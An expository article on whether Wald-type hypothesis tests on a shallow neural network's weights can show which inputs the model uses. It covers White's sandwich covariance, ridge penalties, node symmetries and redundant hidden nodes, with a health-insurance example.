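# Whether hypothesis tests on neural network weights can show which inputs a model uses

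## What it means for a network to use an input

Hypothesis tests on neural network weights are statistical procedures for judging whether an input, such as a patient's age, has any bearing on the outcome the network predicts. The idea comes from regression analysis, where researchers routinely test every coefficient this way. A neural network has a group of weights for each input rather than a single coefficient, so the test covers the whole group.

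People want such tests because regression software lists a coefficient and a p-value for every input, while most network software reports little beyond predictive accuracy. McInerney and Burke (2026), in *Investigating Statistical Inference and Covariate Effects in Shallow Neural Networks*, fitted both kinds of model to 1,338 US health insurance records to predict the medical expenses charged to each plan in a year. The network was clearly more accurate, with a root mean squared error of about $4,630 against $6,110 for linear regression. An analyst can always print the network's weights, but when McInerney and Burke (2023) plotted them in an earlier version of the work, *Feedforward neural networks as statistical models*, they found the plot "not very useful" on its own.

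### The network and its weights

The networks at issue are small. They have p inputs, one hidden layer of q nodes, and one output. Each hidden node takes a weighted sum of the inputs and bends it through a fixed curve, and the output is a weighted sum of the results:

NN(x, θ) = φ_o[ γ_0 + Σ_k γ_k φ_h( ω_0k + Σ_j ω_jk x_j ) ]

Here ω_jk is the weight from input j to hidden node k, γ_k is the weight from hidden node k to the output, and ω_0k and γ_0 are intercepts. θ stands for all of these weights and intercepts. The hidden curve φ_h is usually the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which maps any number s to a value between 0 and 1. The function φ_o returns s unchanged for a continuous outcome and is logistic for a yes-or-no outcome. A group test examines the vector ω_j = (ω_j1, …, ω_jq), which contains the weights from input j to the hidden nodes.

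A network with p input columns and q hidden nodes has (p+2)q + 1 parameters. Each hidden node has p weights and an intercept, which makes (p+1)q, and the output has q weights and an intercept. The insurance network, with eight input columns and two hidden nodes, has 21 parameters.

A made-up network with two inputs and two hidden nodes has nine, few enough to work through by hand. Let x_1 be age, in standard deviations from the average, and let x_2 be 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else. The outcome is medical cost in standardised units, the output intercept γ_0 is −1, and the other eight parameters are these:

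| | Hidden node 1 | Hidden node 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept, ω_0k | −1 | 0.5 |
| Age, ω_1k | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Smoking, ω_2k | 1.5 | 2 |
| Weight to the output, γ_k | 2 | 1 |

For a smoker one standard deviation older than average, the input to node 1 is −1 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 1, which the logistic function converts to 0.731. The input to node 2 is 0.5 − 0.5 + 2 = 2, which becomes 0.881. The prediction is −1 + 2(0.731) + 0.881 = 1.343. For a smoker of average age, the prediction is 1.169, so the age difference adds 0.174. Among non-smokers, it adds only 0.095 (from 0.160 to 0.255).

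So the effect of age depends on smoking, and neither of age's weights, 0.5 and −0.5, measures that effect. Setting one of them to zero would not remove age from the predictions, because age would still reach the output through the other node. Age is certain to have no effect only when both weights are zero, so the natural hypothesis to test is that both are zero.

### Fitting the weights

Analysts usually choose the weights by maximum likelihood. They assume a probability distribution for the outcome given the inputs, then look for the weights that make the observed outcomes most probable. If the errors are normally distributed, this is the same as minimising the sum of squared prediction errors. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss, which standard network software already does.

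Many analysts add a ridge penalty, which network researchers call weight decay. The quantity to maximise becomes

ℓ(θ) = Σ_i log f(y_i | θ) − λ × (the sum of the squared weights, leaving out the intercepts)

where f is the assumed distribution and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty pulls weights towards zero and steadies the estimates. McInerney and Burke use λ = 0.01, at the top of the range that the statistician Brian Ripley recommended in 1994 for least-squares fitting. With λ fixed, the penalty matters less as data accumulate, since the likelihood gains a term with every observation and the penalty does not. No formula delivers the best weights directly. A computer starts from random values and climbs, and it can stop at a peak that is not the highest, so in their simulations McInerney and Burke gave each network ten random starts.

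Fitted weights are therefore estimates, and they vary with the sample. *Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (White, 1989) is a review based on the premise that network training procedures are inherently statistical techniques. The variation can be large. McInerney and Burke generated 1,000 datasets from a network with known weights and fitted a new network to each. With two hidden nodes and 500 observations per dataset, the estimates of a weight whose true value was −0.14 averaged −0.14, but their standard deviation was also 0.14. If the estimates were roughly normal, about one in six had the wrong sign. With 2,000 observations, the standard deviation fell to 0.06. Another weight had a true value of zero, and its estimates scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 0.09 at 1,000 observations.

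### Testing a single coefficient

The terms used in hypothesis testing are easiest to learn from an ordinary regression coefficient. In the insurance regression, the coefficient on the number of dependants is 0.476, which means that each additional dependant is associated with $476 more in charges when the other inputs are equal. Its standard error, an estimate of how much the coefficient would vary from sample to sample, is 0.138. The null hypothesis is that the true coefficient is zero. The estimate is about 3.4 standard errors from zero.

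The p-value is the probability of a result at least that far from zero if the null hypothesis were true. By convention, an analyst rejects the null hypothesis and calls the result significant when the p-value is at most 0.05. Here the p-value is about 0.0006. For residents of the north-west (compared with the north-east), the coefficient is −0.353 with a standard error of 0.476, so it is less than one standard error from zero, and the p-value is 0.459.

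That cut-off sets the type-I error rate, which is the share of samples in which the test rejects a true null hypothesis if the analyst repeats the whole study many times. A test whose actual rate is far above 5% is broken. Power is the share of samples in which the test rejects a false null hypothesis, and it depends on how large the true effect is and how precisely the analyst can estimate it. Suppose that a dependant and a north-western address each truly changed charges by $500. With the standard errors above, the test would detect the effect of a dependant in about 95% of samples and the effect of the address in about 18%. The non-significant result for the north-west, with a 95% confidence interval from about −$1,290 to +$580, is therefore poor evidence that region makes no difference.

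Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, explain that a p-value is calculated assuming that the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the model are true. This matters for networks because a tiny p-value may mean that the null hypothesis is false or that another assumption is. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and it does not measure the size of an effect. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with over 15,000 participants, including statisticians and methodology instructors, and found misreadings in every group. One common mistake was to take statistical significance for practical importance, and the phrase "a significant input" can easily lead readers to make it.

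### Three claims behind the word "use"

Suppose a group test on the insurance network gives a small p-value for age, and someone concludes that the network uses age. That person could mean any of three things.

One meaning is population dependence. For example, among insured people at large, expected charges change with age when the other inputs stay fixed. This would be true even if nobody had ever fitted a network. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, argue that in many settings analysts want this sort of knowledge more than an account of a model's internals. Keeping the other inputs fixed is essential to the definition. In one of their examples, the outcome equals one input, and a second input is a noisy copy of the first. The copy predicts the outcome well on its own but adds nothing once the original is known. Population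 dependence also differs from causation. If an input affects the outcome only through another measured input, fixing that other input hides the causal effect.

A different claim is that at least one weight leaving age is nonzero in the best network of a given size. The best network has the weights that would predict best, for a fixed number of hidden nodes, if data were unlimited. In work on the statistical risk of neural networks, Barron distinguishes an estimated network from "the best network of a given size and architecture" and calls the difference in their risks the estimation error. The best network is an ideal that a fitted network approaches as the sample grows.

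The remaining claim is reliance, meaning that this particular fitted network's predictions change when age changes. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) call the exact condition for no reliance the global functional null. A function f does not depend on input j if some function g of the other inputs alone equals f everywhere, or equivalently if changing x_j alone never changes f's output. The condition involves only the fitted function, not the data.

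*xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes measures of input importance by whether they describe a single fitted model, the learning algorithm, or the process that generated the data. The second category covers the models that an algorithm produces from samples of a given size, including how those models vary from sample to sample, so it is not quite the same as the best network.

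In the literal sense, a fitted network almost always relies on every input it is given, so this kind of reliance is not worth testing. A fitted weight can be exactly zero only if the slope of the data-fitting error with respect to that weight is zero there, which practically never happens with continuous measurements. A ridge penalty does not help, because its own slope, 2λω, is zero at ω = 0 and so cannot hold the weight there against even a slight slope in the error. In the insurance network, the two weights leaving the north-west indicator are −0.08 and 0.19, although the group test on them gives a p-value of 0.415. Changing a customer's region therefore changes the prediction. The scatter around the true-zero weight in the simulations implies that this would generally happen even if region had no effect in the population. Reading the weights, or changing the input and watching the output,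 is enough to show whether a fitted network relies on an input, and the only interesting question left is how much the output changes.

A test on weights is about the best network. Its null hypothesis, ω_j = 0, refers to the values the fitted weights would settle on with unlimited data, and the fitted weights are noisy estimates of those values. Drawing a conclusion about population dependence also requires assuming that a network with q hidden nodes can reproduce the true relationship between inputs and expected outcome. McInerney and Burke build this assumption into their model by setting the expected outcome equal to NN(x, θ). Their simulated data satisfy it by construction, but real data may not.

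Raskutti and colleagues use a linear model instead of a network to show what can go wrong. In their example, x_1 is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and both x_2 and the outcome equal the square of x_1. Once x_1 is known, x_2 adds no information about the outcome. The best linear model still needs x_2, because a straight line in x_1 cannot fit a parabola. An analyst who tested the coefficient on x_2 would be right to reject zero, but wrong to conclude that x_2 carries information that x_1 does not. The opposite error can also occur. If the linear model includes only x_1, its best slope is zero, even though x_1 completely determines the outcome. A network with enough hidden nodes avoids both errors because it can fit the parabola.

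When a network is trained to minimise squared error, a test on its weights can show only whether an input affects the expected outcome. The best predictor is the conditional mean, so the best network's weights do not reflect an input that changes only the spread of the outcome. Ewald and colleagues construct an example in which a model with the lowest possible squared error does not rely on an input, even though the outcome's distribution depends on it.

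## How the Wald test on an input's weights is built

A Wald test measures how far an estimate lies from zero, in units of its standard error. When it covers several estimates at once, their covariance matrix replaces the standard error. Fitting the network gives the weights, but the test also requires a measure of how much they would vary from sample to sample, which a theorem in White's 1989 review provides.

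McInerney and Burke note that White also discussed the group test, but say that to their knowledge "it is never used in practice". Some earlier work comes close. Anders and Korn, in *Model selection in neural networks*, examined how hypothesis tests could help choose a network's structure. Briesch (2012), in *Statistically Based Weight Pruning in Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, used Wald and t-statistics to decide which weights to delete, with mixed results on sunspot data.

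### White's theorem

Let l(z, θ) be the loss on a single observation z, for example half the squared prediction error. The weights of the best network, θ*, minimise the expected loss in the population, and the fitted weights, θ̂, minimise the average loss over the n observations in the sample. The theorem, as restated by La Rocca and Perna (2015), in *Model Selection for Neural Network Models*, is that θ̂ converges to θ* as n grows, and that

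√n(θ̂ − θ*) → N(0, A⁻¹BA⁻¹)

A = E[∇²l(z, θ*)]

B = E[∇l(z, θ*) ∇l(z, θ*)ᵀ]

Here ∇l is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, and ∇²l is the matrix of second derivatives. A describes how sharply the expected loss curves upwards around the best weights, and B describes how much the slopes differ between observations. Weights are easy to estimate when A is large and B is small. (La Rocca and Perna's printed formula omits the inverse sign on the last A, which is a misprint.)

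The argument behind the formula is short. At the fitted weights, the average slope of the loss in the sample is zero. Close to θ*, the average slope changes roughly in a straight line, at a rate given by A. If ḡ is the average slope in the sample at θ*, then

0 ≈ ḡ + A(θ̂ − θ*), so θ̂ − θ* ≈ −A⁻¹ḡ

In the population, the slopes at θ* average zero because θ* is a minimum. In a sample, their average ḡ differs slightly from zero, and by the central limit theorem it is approximately normal with covariance B/n. Multiplying this covariance by A⁻¹ on both sides gives the covariance of the fitted weights, A⁻¹BA⁻¹/n. Geyer (2013) gives this derivation for maximum likelihood in his lecture notes, *5601 Notes*, and explains that statisticians call the result a sandwich because B sits between two copies of A⁻¹.

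Each condition of the theorem supports a step in the argument:

- The observations are independent draws from one population, so that averages settle down and the central limit theorem applies.
- The loss is a smooth function of the weights. La Rocca and Perna require a hidden curve with derivatives of every order, which the logistic function has. The rectified linear unit, a popular alternative with a kink at zero, does not.
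- There is a single best set of weights, and it lies inside the permitted region, not on its edge. At an edge the loss could still be sloping downwards, and the starting equation would be false.
- A and B are nonsingular, meaning that they have inverses. A singular A means that the weights can move in some direction without changing the loss to second order, so the data cannot pin them down in the usual way. Redundant hidden nodes cause exactly this.

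None of these conditions says that the network is correct. Kuan, in *Artificial Neural Networks*, shows what the weights estimate when it is not. If f(x, θ) is the network's prediction, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[y − f(x, θ)]² = E[y − E(y|x)]² + E[E(y|x) − f(x, θ)]²

The first part is the noise around the expected outcome, which doesn't depend on the network. θ* therefore minimises the second part, so it gives the closest approximation to the expected outcome that q hidden nodes allow. The null hypothesis of the group test is that input j's weights are zero in that approximation.

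"Closest" means closest on average over the population's inputs, so the answer can change with the population even if the underlying relationship does not. For instance, the best straight line through the parabola y = x² is flat when x is spread evenly from −1 to 1, but has a slope of 1 when x is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A test of whether the slope is zero would correctly give opposite answers in the two populations.

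### Training has to reach the optimum

The derivation assumes that the slope of the training objective is zero at the fitted weights. Early stopping violates this assumption because the analyst deliberately halts training before the optimum, usually when predictions on held-out data stop improving. La Rocca and Perna list early stopping among the most popular ways of controlling a network's complexity.

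Suppose each training step closes 1% of the gap between a single weight and its optimum. After 100 steps, 37% of the gap remains (0.99 to the power of 100). The stopped weight is therefore 63% optimum and 37% starting value, but White's covariance formula describes only the optimum. If the true weight is zero and every run starts from zero, the stopped weight varies less than the formula implies, and the test rejects too seldom. The weight varies more, and the test rejects too often, if the random starting values have a standard deviation more than about twice the weight's standard error. With plain gradient descent, the problem is worst for the weights that the data determine least well, because training moves slowly where the loss is nearly flat.

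Failure to converge matters even when it is accidental. In *Statistical Methods for Modelling Neural Networks*, Medeiros and Teräsvirta (2001) test whether a network needs another hidden node. They warn that numerical trouble in small samples can leave the slope of the loss slightly off zero and distort the test's error rate, so they remove the leftover slope with an extra regression before computing their statistic. To fit the network, they recommend algorithms such as BFGS and Levenberg–Marquardt, which use all the data at every step and approximate the curvature of the loss.

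Kuan explains that when training updates the weights one observation at a time, the estimates converge to θ* only if the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, shrinks towards zero at a suitable pace, such as 1/t at step t. With a constant learning rate, the weights keep fluctuating. *Online Steepest Descent Yields Weights with Nonnormal Limiting Distribution* proves, from an exact analysis of the one-dimensional case, that these fluctuations do not in general follow a normal distribution. A p-value from White's formula is therefore unjustified when the learning rate is constant, however long training lasts.

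White's formula also leaves out any variation that comes from landing on different optima. *A Comparison of Some Error Estimates for Neural Network Models* (Tibshirani, 1996) compared standard errors for network predictions computed from the curvature of the loss, the sandwich formula, and the bootstrap, which refits the network to resampled data. The bootstrap did best, partly because it captured the effect of the random starting weights. Tibshirani studied predictions, not weights, but the formulas omit this variation in both cases. McInerney and Burke's repeated random starts reduce the problem.

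### Testing one weight, then the group

Let Σ̂ be the estimated covariance matrix of the fitted weights. Its diagonal holds their squared standard errors. For the weight from input j to hidden node k, the single-weight test uses

ω̂_jk² / (squared standard error of ω̂_jk)

If the true weight is zero, the Wald statistic is approximately the square of a standard normal variable, which has a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The 5% cut-off is 3.84, or 1.96 squared.

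A chi-square variable with q degrees of freedom is the sum of q such squares, provided that the normal variables are independent. The q weights leaving an input are usually correlated, so adding up their squared ratios would give the wrong distribution. The group test first removes the correlation. Let Σ̂_j be the q-by-q block of Σ̂ that belongs to input j, and factor it as LLᵀ. If the true weights are all zero, the q entries of L⁻¹ω̂_j are approximately independent standard normal variables. The sum of their squares is

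W = ω̂_jᵀ Σ̂_j⁻¹ ω̂_j

and W approximately follows a chi-square distribution with q degrees of freedom. The 5% cut-off is 5.99 for two hidden nodes, 9.49 for four and 12.59 for six.

Correlation between the weight estimates can change whether the test finds an input significant. Suppose a network has two hidden nodes and both of an input's weights are 1.5 standard errors above zero, so neither is significant alone (p = 0.13). If the correlation between the two estimates is r, the formula reduces to W = 4.5/(1 + r).

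| Correlation between the two estimates | W | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 22.5 | 0.00001 |
| 0 | 4.5 | 0.11 |
| +0.8 | 2.5 | 0.29 |

The sum of the two weights explains the pattern. Dividing each weight by its standard error gives each estimate a variance of 1, and the two then sum to 3. With a correlation of −0.8, errors in the two estimates tend to cancel, and the variance of the sum is 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4. The sum is then about 4.7 standard errors from zero, and the square of that distance is 3²/0.4 = 22.5. With a correlation of +0.8, the variance of the sum is 3.6, and the sum is only about 1.6 standard errors from zero.

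Strong negative correlation arises when two hidden nodes respond similarly to the inputs and push the prediction in the same direction. Raising an input's weight in one node and lowering it in the other then hardly changes the predictions, so how the nodes share the effect cannot be determined from the data, even though there may be clear evidence that the effect exists. More generally, W is the largest squared ratio of estimate to standard error among all weighted sums of the q weights, so the group test can find a pattern that every single-weight test misses.

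An input can also have a significant weight but fail the group test, because the group test has a higher cut-off. In the two-node insurance network, the indicator for men has weights of −0.11 and 0.06. The weight of −0.11 is significant at the 5% level on its own, but the group test gives p = 0.101. The indicator for the south-east also has one significant weight, −0.16, and a group p-value of 0.080. Calling an input significant whenever any of its weights is significant would give it q chances to pass by luck. If an input had six independently estimated weights, all truly zero, at least one would pass in 26% of samples.

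The same formula works for any set of weights. For example, region enters the insurance network as three indicator columns, each comparing one region with the north-east. McInerney and Burke test each column separately and get p-values of 0.415, 0.080 and 0.016. To find out whether region matters at all, an analyst would test the six weights from the three columns together, and the result would depend less on which region served as the baseline.

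### Relabelling and flipping hidden nodes

White's theorem requires a single best set of weights, but strictly speaking no network of this kind has one. Swapping two hidden nodes along with all their weights leaves the predictions unchanged. Flipping the sign of a node does too, because the logistic function satisfies φ(−s) = 1 − φ(s). For node k, this flip reverses the signs of the intercept and every weight going into the node, reverses the sign of its output weight γ_k, and adds the old γ_k to the output intercept.

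In the made-up network with age and smoking, flipping the second node reverses the signs of its intercept (0.5 to −0.5), age weight (−0.5 to 0.5), smoking weight (2 to −2) and output weight (1 to −1). The output intercept goes from −1 to 0. For the older smoker, the node now outputs 0.119 instead of 0.881, and the prediction is 0 + 2(0.731) − 0.119 = 1.343, the same as before. But age's weights have changed from (0.5, −0.5) to (0.5, 0.5).

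A network with q hidden nodes has 2^q × q! equivalent sets of weights, counting every combination of swaps and flips. That is 8 sets for two nodes and 46,080 for six. These copies have little effect on the theorem because each is the only optimum in its neighbourhood. La Rocca and Perna cite White for the conclusion that multiple minima have no essential effect in large samples.

They do no harm to the group test either. A swap or flip multiplies ω̂_j by a matrix P that reorders its entries and changes some signs, and the covariance block becomes PΣ̂_jPᵀ. The new statistic is

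(Pω̂_j)ᵀ (PΣ̂_jPᵀ)⁻¹ (Pω̂_j) = ω̂_jᵀ Σ̂_j⁻¹ ω̂_j

because each P cancels with its inverse. In the example with two weights 1.5 standard errors above zero and a correlation of −0.8, flipping the second node turns the ratios into 1.5 and −1.5 and the correlation into +0.8. W is still 22.5.

A single-weight test lacks this protection. Its p-value is also the same after a flip, but after a swap "hidden node 1" refers to a different node. If a colleague refits the network from other random starts, the p-value for "age to node 1" may appear under node 2. McInerney and Burke had to reorder and flip the nodes of every fitted network in their simulations to match the true weights before they could count how often a single-weight test rejected. This matching isn't possible with real data because there are no true weights to match.

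An analyst can fix the labels by convention. Medeiros and Teräsvirta suggest ordering the nodes by their output weights and requiring the weights from one chosen input to be positive. The ordering rule works as long as the output weights are clearly different. The sign rule is awkward for testing. If the chosen input is irrelevant, its true weights are zero and lie on the edge of the permitted region, where White's theorem does not apply. Requiring positive output weights instead avoids this problem. Even with stable labels, a single weight describes an input's effect on one unobserved hidden node, so La Rocca and Perna caution that focusing on single weights "might be misleading".

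### The covariance with a ridge penalty

McInerney and Burke adapt the test to networks fitted with a ridge penalty. Let I_o be the information matrix, which contains the second derivatives of the negative log-likelihood without the penalty, summed over the sample. Their estimated covariance is

Σ̂ = (I_o + 2λI)⁻¹ I_o (I_o + 2λI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The derivation follows the same route as White's. The penalty λω² has a second derivative of 2λ, so it adds 2λ to the curvature, and I_o + 2λI becomes the bread. The penalty is the same in every sample, so it adds nothing to the variation in the slopes, and the filling is I_o alone. (The formula adds 2λ for the intercepts as well, although the penalty leaves them out. At λ = 0.01 this is a trivial discrepancy.) The practical benefit is that I_o + 2λI usually has an inverse even when I_o is close to singular.

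McInerney and Burke call this a sandwich formula. It has the same form as White's, but they calculate the middle term from the curvature, whereas White calculates his, B, from the slopes that the data produce. The curvature equals the variation in the slopes only if the assumed model is true, and White's formula is valuable because it doesn't rely on that assumption. Without a penalty, McInerney and Burke's formula reduces to the inverse of I_o, the standard likelihood covariance.

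Squared-error loss makes the difference explicit. If e is the error y − f(x, θ*), then

A = E[∇f ∇fᵀ] − E[e ∇²f] and B = E[e² ∇f ∇fᵀ]

If the network reproduces the expected outcome exactly, the second term of A is zero. If the errors also have the same variance σ² at all values of the inputs, then B = σ²A, and White's covariance simplifies to σ²A⁻¹, which is what the likelihood formula estimates. When either assumption fails, the two formulas generally give different results, and only White's is right in large samples. White had already shown in 1982 that standard Wald tests are invalid when the model is misspecified, but that a more general version remains valid.

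The size of the error depends on which input values have the noisier observations. An example is the model y = wx + e with a true w of zero. Half the observations have x = 1 or −1 and an error variance of 1. The other half have x = 3 or −3 and an error variance of 4. Then A is the average of x², which is 5, and B is the average of x²e², which is 18.5. White's variance for √n ŵ is 18.5/25 = 0.74. The likelihood formula divides the average error variance, 2.5, by 5 and gets 0.50. Its standard error is 18% too small, and a nominal 5% test rejects in about 11% of samples, however large the sample size. If the two error variances are swapped, the likelihood formula overstates the variance, and the test rejects in less than 1% of samples.

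Medical costs could easily behave like the version in which the test rejects too often, since bills may vary more among older patients or smokers. McInerney and Burke's model for a continuous outcome assumes constant variance. With a yes-or-no outcome this worry disappears, because the probability of a "yes" fixes the variance, but the network can still have the wrong shape. In principle, the repair is simply to keep the outer term of the sandwich formula, I_o + 2λI, and replace the middle term with the sum over observations of ∇l ∇lᵀ, using the negative log-likelihood as the loss. Briesch's abstract reports that the covariance matrix used there for pruning is asymptotically equivalent to White's correction for unequal variances, so neural network researchers have already used this kind of repair.

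### How many degrees of freedom

McInerney and Burke also change the reference distribution. They compare W with a chi-square distribution that has not q but

q̃ = tr(SASᵀ), with A = (I_o + 2λI)⁻¹ I_o

degrees of freedom. S is a matrix of zeros and ones that selects the q weights of input j, and the trace, tr, adds up the diagonal, so q̃ is the sum of the q diagonal entries of A that belong to that input. This A is a different matrix from White's. White's A is the curvature of the expected loss, while McInerney and Burke's A describes shrinkage. With only one weight it would be I_o/(I_o + 2λ), the fraction of the unpenalised estimate that survives the penalty. McInerney and Burke note that q̃ is close to q when λ is small.

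Statisticians use traces like this to measure a penalised model's flexibility as an effective number of parameters. This number is less settled for networks than for ridge regression. *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom* (2026) compares two estimates of it for networks and finds that they can diverge when the model is misspecified. McInerney and Burke's *A Statistical-Modelling Approach to Feedforward Neural Network Model Selection* (2022) tests the effective number in the Bayesian information criterion, which selects a model by weighing its fit against its number of parameters. With 500 observations, the false discovery rate for inputs was 18% using the effective number and 3% using the plain parameter count. The effective number penalised superfluous nodes too lightly, so the procedure chose networks that were too large.

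The effective count has a more basic problem in a Wald test. If ω̂_j is normal with mean zero and covariance Σ_j, then W, which standardises ω̂_j by that same covariance, follows a chi-square distribution with exactly q degrees of freedom, regardless of how Σ_j arose or how much a penalty shrank the estimates. This calculation is new and does not come from McInerney and Burke.

Suppose a single weight has information 0.02 and λ is 0.01, so that 2λ is also 0.02. The penalty halves both the estimate and its standard error, so their ratio is the same as it would be without a penalty. The square of that ratio has one degree of freedom, but the formula for q̃ gives 0.5. The covariance matrix already accounts for the shrinkage, so reducing the degrees of freedom counts it a second time.

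Fewer degrees of freedom mean a lower cut-off, so the test rejects too often. For an input with six hidden nodes and six true zeros, the rates are:

| Degrees of freedom used | 5% cut-off | Actual rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12.59 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 11.07 | 8.6% |
| 4 | 9.49 | 14.8% |
| 3 | 7.81 | 25% |

The mean-zero assumption is not quite exact under a ridge penalty. The penalty shrinks the weights of relevant inputs, which can shift an irrelevant input's weights slightly away from zero. But this shift also causes extra rejections, so a lower cut-off would produce even more.

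In most applications the whole issue is negligible. Rearranging the formula gives

q − q̃ = 2λ × (the sum of input j's q diagonal entries in (I_o + 2λI)⁻¹)

and for weights that the data determine well, those entries are close to the squared standard errors. In McInerney and Burke's simulations with two hidden nodes and 500 observations, the weights from one relevant input had standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.06. With λ = 0.01, the gap is about 0.02 × (0.0196 + 0.0036), or 0.0005 of a degree of freedom. For the same input in a network with six hidden nodes and five relevant inputs, it is about 0.003. A heavier penalty of λ = 0.1 and six weights with standard errors of 0.5 would bring q̃ down to about 5.7 and raise the rejection rate to about 6%.

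The test can lose two degrees of freedom at λ = 0.01 only if the diagonal entries add up to 100. With a valid information matrix, no entry can exceed 1/(2λ) = 50, so the data would have to contain almost no information about at least two of the weights. That can happen when a network has redundant hidden nodes, but the normal approximation is then doubtful too. Using q degrees of freedom removes one source of false positives when the weights are poorly determined, and otherwise changes almost nothing.

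## When redundant hidden nodes break the theory

A network with redundant hidden nodes violates the conditions of White's theorem, because some of its weights can change without changing any prediction. The group test statistic then no longer follows a chi-square distribution, and a nonzero weight does not imply that an input has an effect.

### What makes a node redundant

In 1992 the mathematician Héctor Sussmann worked out exactly when a network of this kind has a node to spare. In McInerney and Burke's statement of the result, at least one of three conditions must hold:

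- A node's output weight γ_k is zero, so nothing from that node reaches the output.
- A node's weighted sum is the same for every observation. The node then adds a constant, which the output intercept can absorb.
- Two nodes have the same weighted sum for every observation, or the same sum with opposite signs. One node can then do the work of both.

*Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) turns these conditions into a procedure for removing spare nodes. The procedure absorbs constant nodes into the output bias, merges matching nodes by combining their output weights, and deletes any node whose output weight is then zero. The result is the smallest network that computes the same function. The hyperbolic tangent is a stretched and shifted logistic function, so the results also apply to logistic networks.

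The simplest case is a relationship that needs one hidden node, with an output weight of 3, and an analyst who fits two. If both nodes have the same incoming weights, and therefore the same weighted sum s, their joint contribution is

γ_1 φ_h(s) + γ_2 φ_h(s) = (γ_1 + γ_2) φ_h(s)

The predictions depend on the output weights γ_1 and γ_2 only through their sum. The pairs (1, 2), (3, 0) and (10, −7) therefore give identical predictions, and no amount of data can distinguish them. The prediction has the same slope, φ_h(s), with respect to both weights, so two rows of the information matrix are identical and the matrix has no inverse. A ridge penalty would favour (1.5, 1.5), which has the smallest sum of squares of any pair that adds to 3, but that choice does not depend on the data.

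In *Likelihood Ratio of Unidentifiable Models and Multilayer Neural Networks*, Fukumizu uses nearly the same example and points out another set of solutions, in which γ_1 is 3, γ_2 is zero, and the incoming weights of node 2 can take any values.

Sussmann proved that when no node is redundant, the 2^q × q! copies made by swaps and sign flips are the only weights that give the same function. Farrugia-Roberts proved that when there is a spare node, a continuous path connects any two equivalent sets of weights without changing the predictions along the way. For example, the spare node can take a copy of node 1's incoming weights, and node 1's output weight can then shift gradually to the spare node, which frees node 1 to take over from node 2. The separate peaks in the likelihood therefore join into one ridge.

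### When no effect means zero weights

In a sigmoid network without redundant nodes, input j has no effect exactly when all its weights are zero. One direction is obvious, since an input with zero weights never enters the calculation. The other takes a short proof:

1. Suppose the predictions never change with x_j. They are then the same as if x_j were always 0, so replacing ω_j by zeros leaves the function unchanged.
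2. The function needs all q nodes, so the altered network has no redundant node either.
3. By Sussmann's theorem, swaps and flips turn the altered network into the original one.
4. Swaps and flips only reorder the entries of ω_j and change their signs, so they turn zeros into zeros. The original ω_j was therefore zero.

This equivalence lets an analyst read ω_j = 0 as "input j has no effect on the network's output", but it fails when the network has redundant nodes. Suppose age has weights of 0 into node 1 and −0.5 into node 2, and node 2 has an output weight of 0. Age then has a nonzero weight but cannot affect the prediction.

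Cancelling nodes give another counterexample. In a network with three nodes, let smoking have weights of 0, 1.5 and 1.5. If nodes 2 and 3 also share their other incoming weights, and their output weights are 2 and −2, they cancel for every customer. Flipping node 3 changes its smoking weight to −1.5 and its output weight to 2. This makes the cancellation harder to spot because the two nodes look like separate contributors, even though their contributions always sum to exactly 2.

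The proof also assumes that x_j can take a continuous range of values. Many inputs, including smoking, are only ever 0 or 1, and this allows a further exception, which does not come from Sussmann or from McInerney and Burke:

| | Hidden node 1 | Hidden node 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −1 | 1 |
| Age | 1 | 1 |
| Smoking | 2 | −2 |
| Weight to the output | 1 | 1 |

The weighted sums are age − 1 and age + 1 for a non-smoker, and age + 1 and age − 1 for a smoker. Changing smoking status therefore swaps the two nodes' values and leaves the prediction the same. Neither node is redundant, because the curve in age needs both, and the information matrix has an inverse. Setting both smoking weights to zero would fit equally well, so the result of a group test would depend on which solution the optimiser found. This exception requires two nodes with equal output weights and equal weights on every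 other input, which would rarely happen exactly with real data.

### Testing whether a hidden node is needed

One safeguard is to test each hidden node and delete the unnecessary ones, although this is harder than testing an input. If age has no effect and the network has no redundant node, age's weights have a true value of zero, and the data still determine all the other weights. But if a hidden node is unnecessary because its output weight is zero, its incoming weights have no true value. Medeiros and Teräsvirta note that testing whether the incoming weights are zero does not help, because if they are, the node's output weight and intercept are undetermined.

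The fitting algorithm searches for the values of these undefined incoming weights that let the node best match the noise in the sample. As with testing an input's weights one at a time, each extra shape the algorithm tries for the node is another chance to get a significant result by luck.

Lee, White and Granger (1993), in *Testing for neglected nonlinearity in time series models*, avoid the search by choosing the incoming weights at random. They ask whether a linear regression would benefit from any hidden nodes:

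1. Fit the linear regression and keep its residuals.
2. Create 10 or 20 "phantom" hidden nodes with random incoming weights between −2 and 2, chosen without looking at the data.
3. Condense the phantom nodes' outputs, which are highly correlated, into two or three principal components.
4. Regress the residuals on these components and the original inputs, and multiply the resulting R² by n.

If the linear model is right, nR² approximately follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are components. Every unknown is now an ordinary regression coefficient, so the usual theory applies. In simulations of a linear time series with only 50 observations, the actual 5% cut-off for two components was 5.52, close to the theoretical 5.99.

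The drawback is that the test result depends on which phantom nodes are randomly drawn. In *Testing for Neglected Nonlinearity Using Artificial Neural Networks*, Lee, Xi and Zhang (2013) point out that averaging over many simulated datasets hides this problem, but an analyst has only one dataset. On a single dataset, the p-value from 20 phantom nodes varied widely between draws. With 1,000 nodes it was stable, even though the samples had only about 200 observations.

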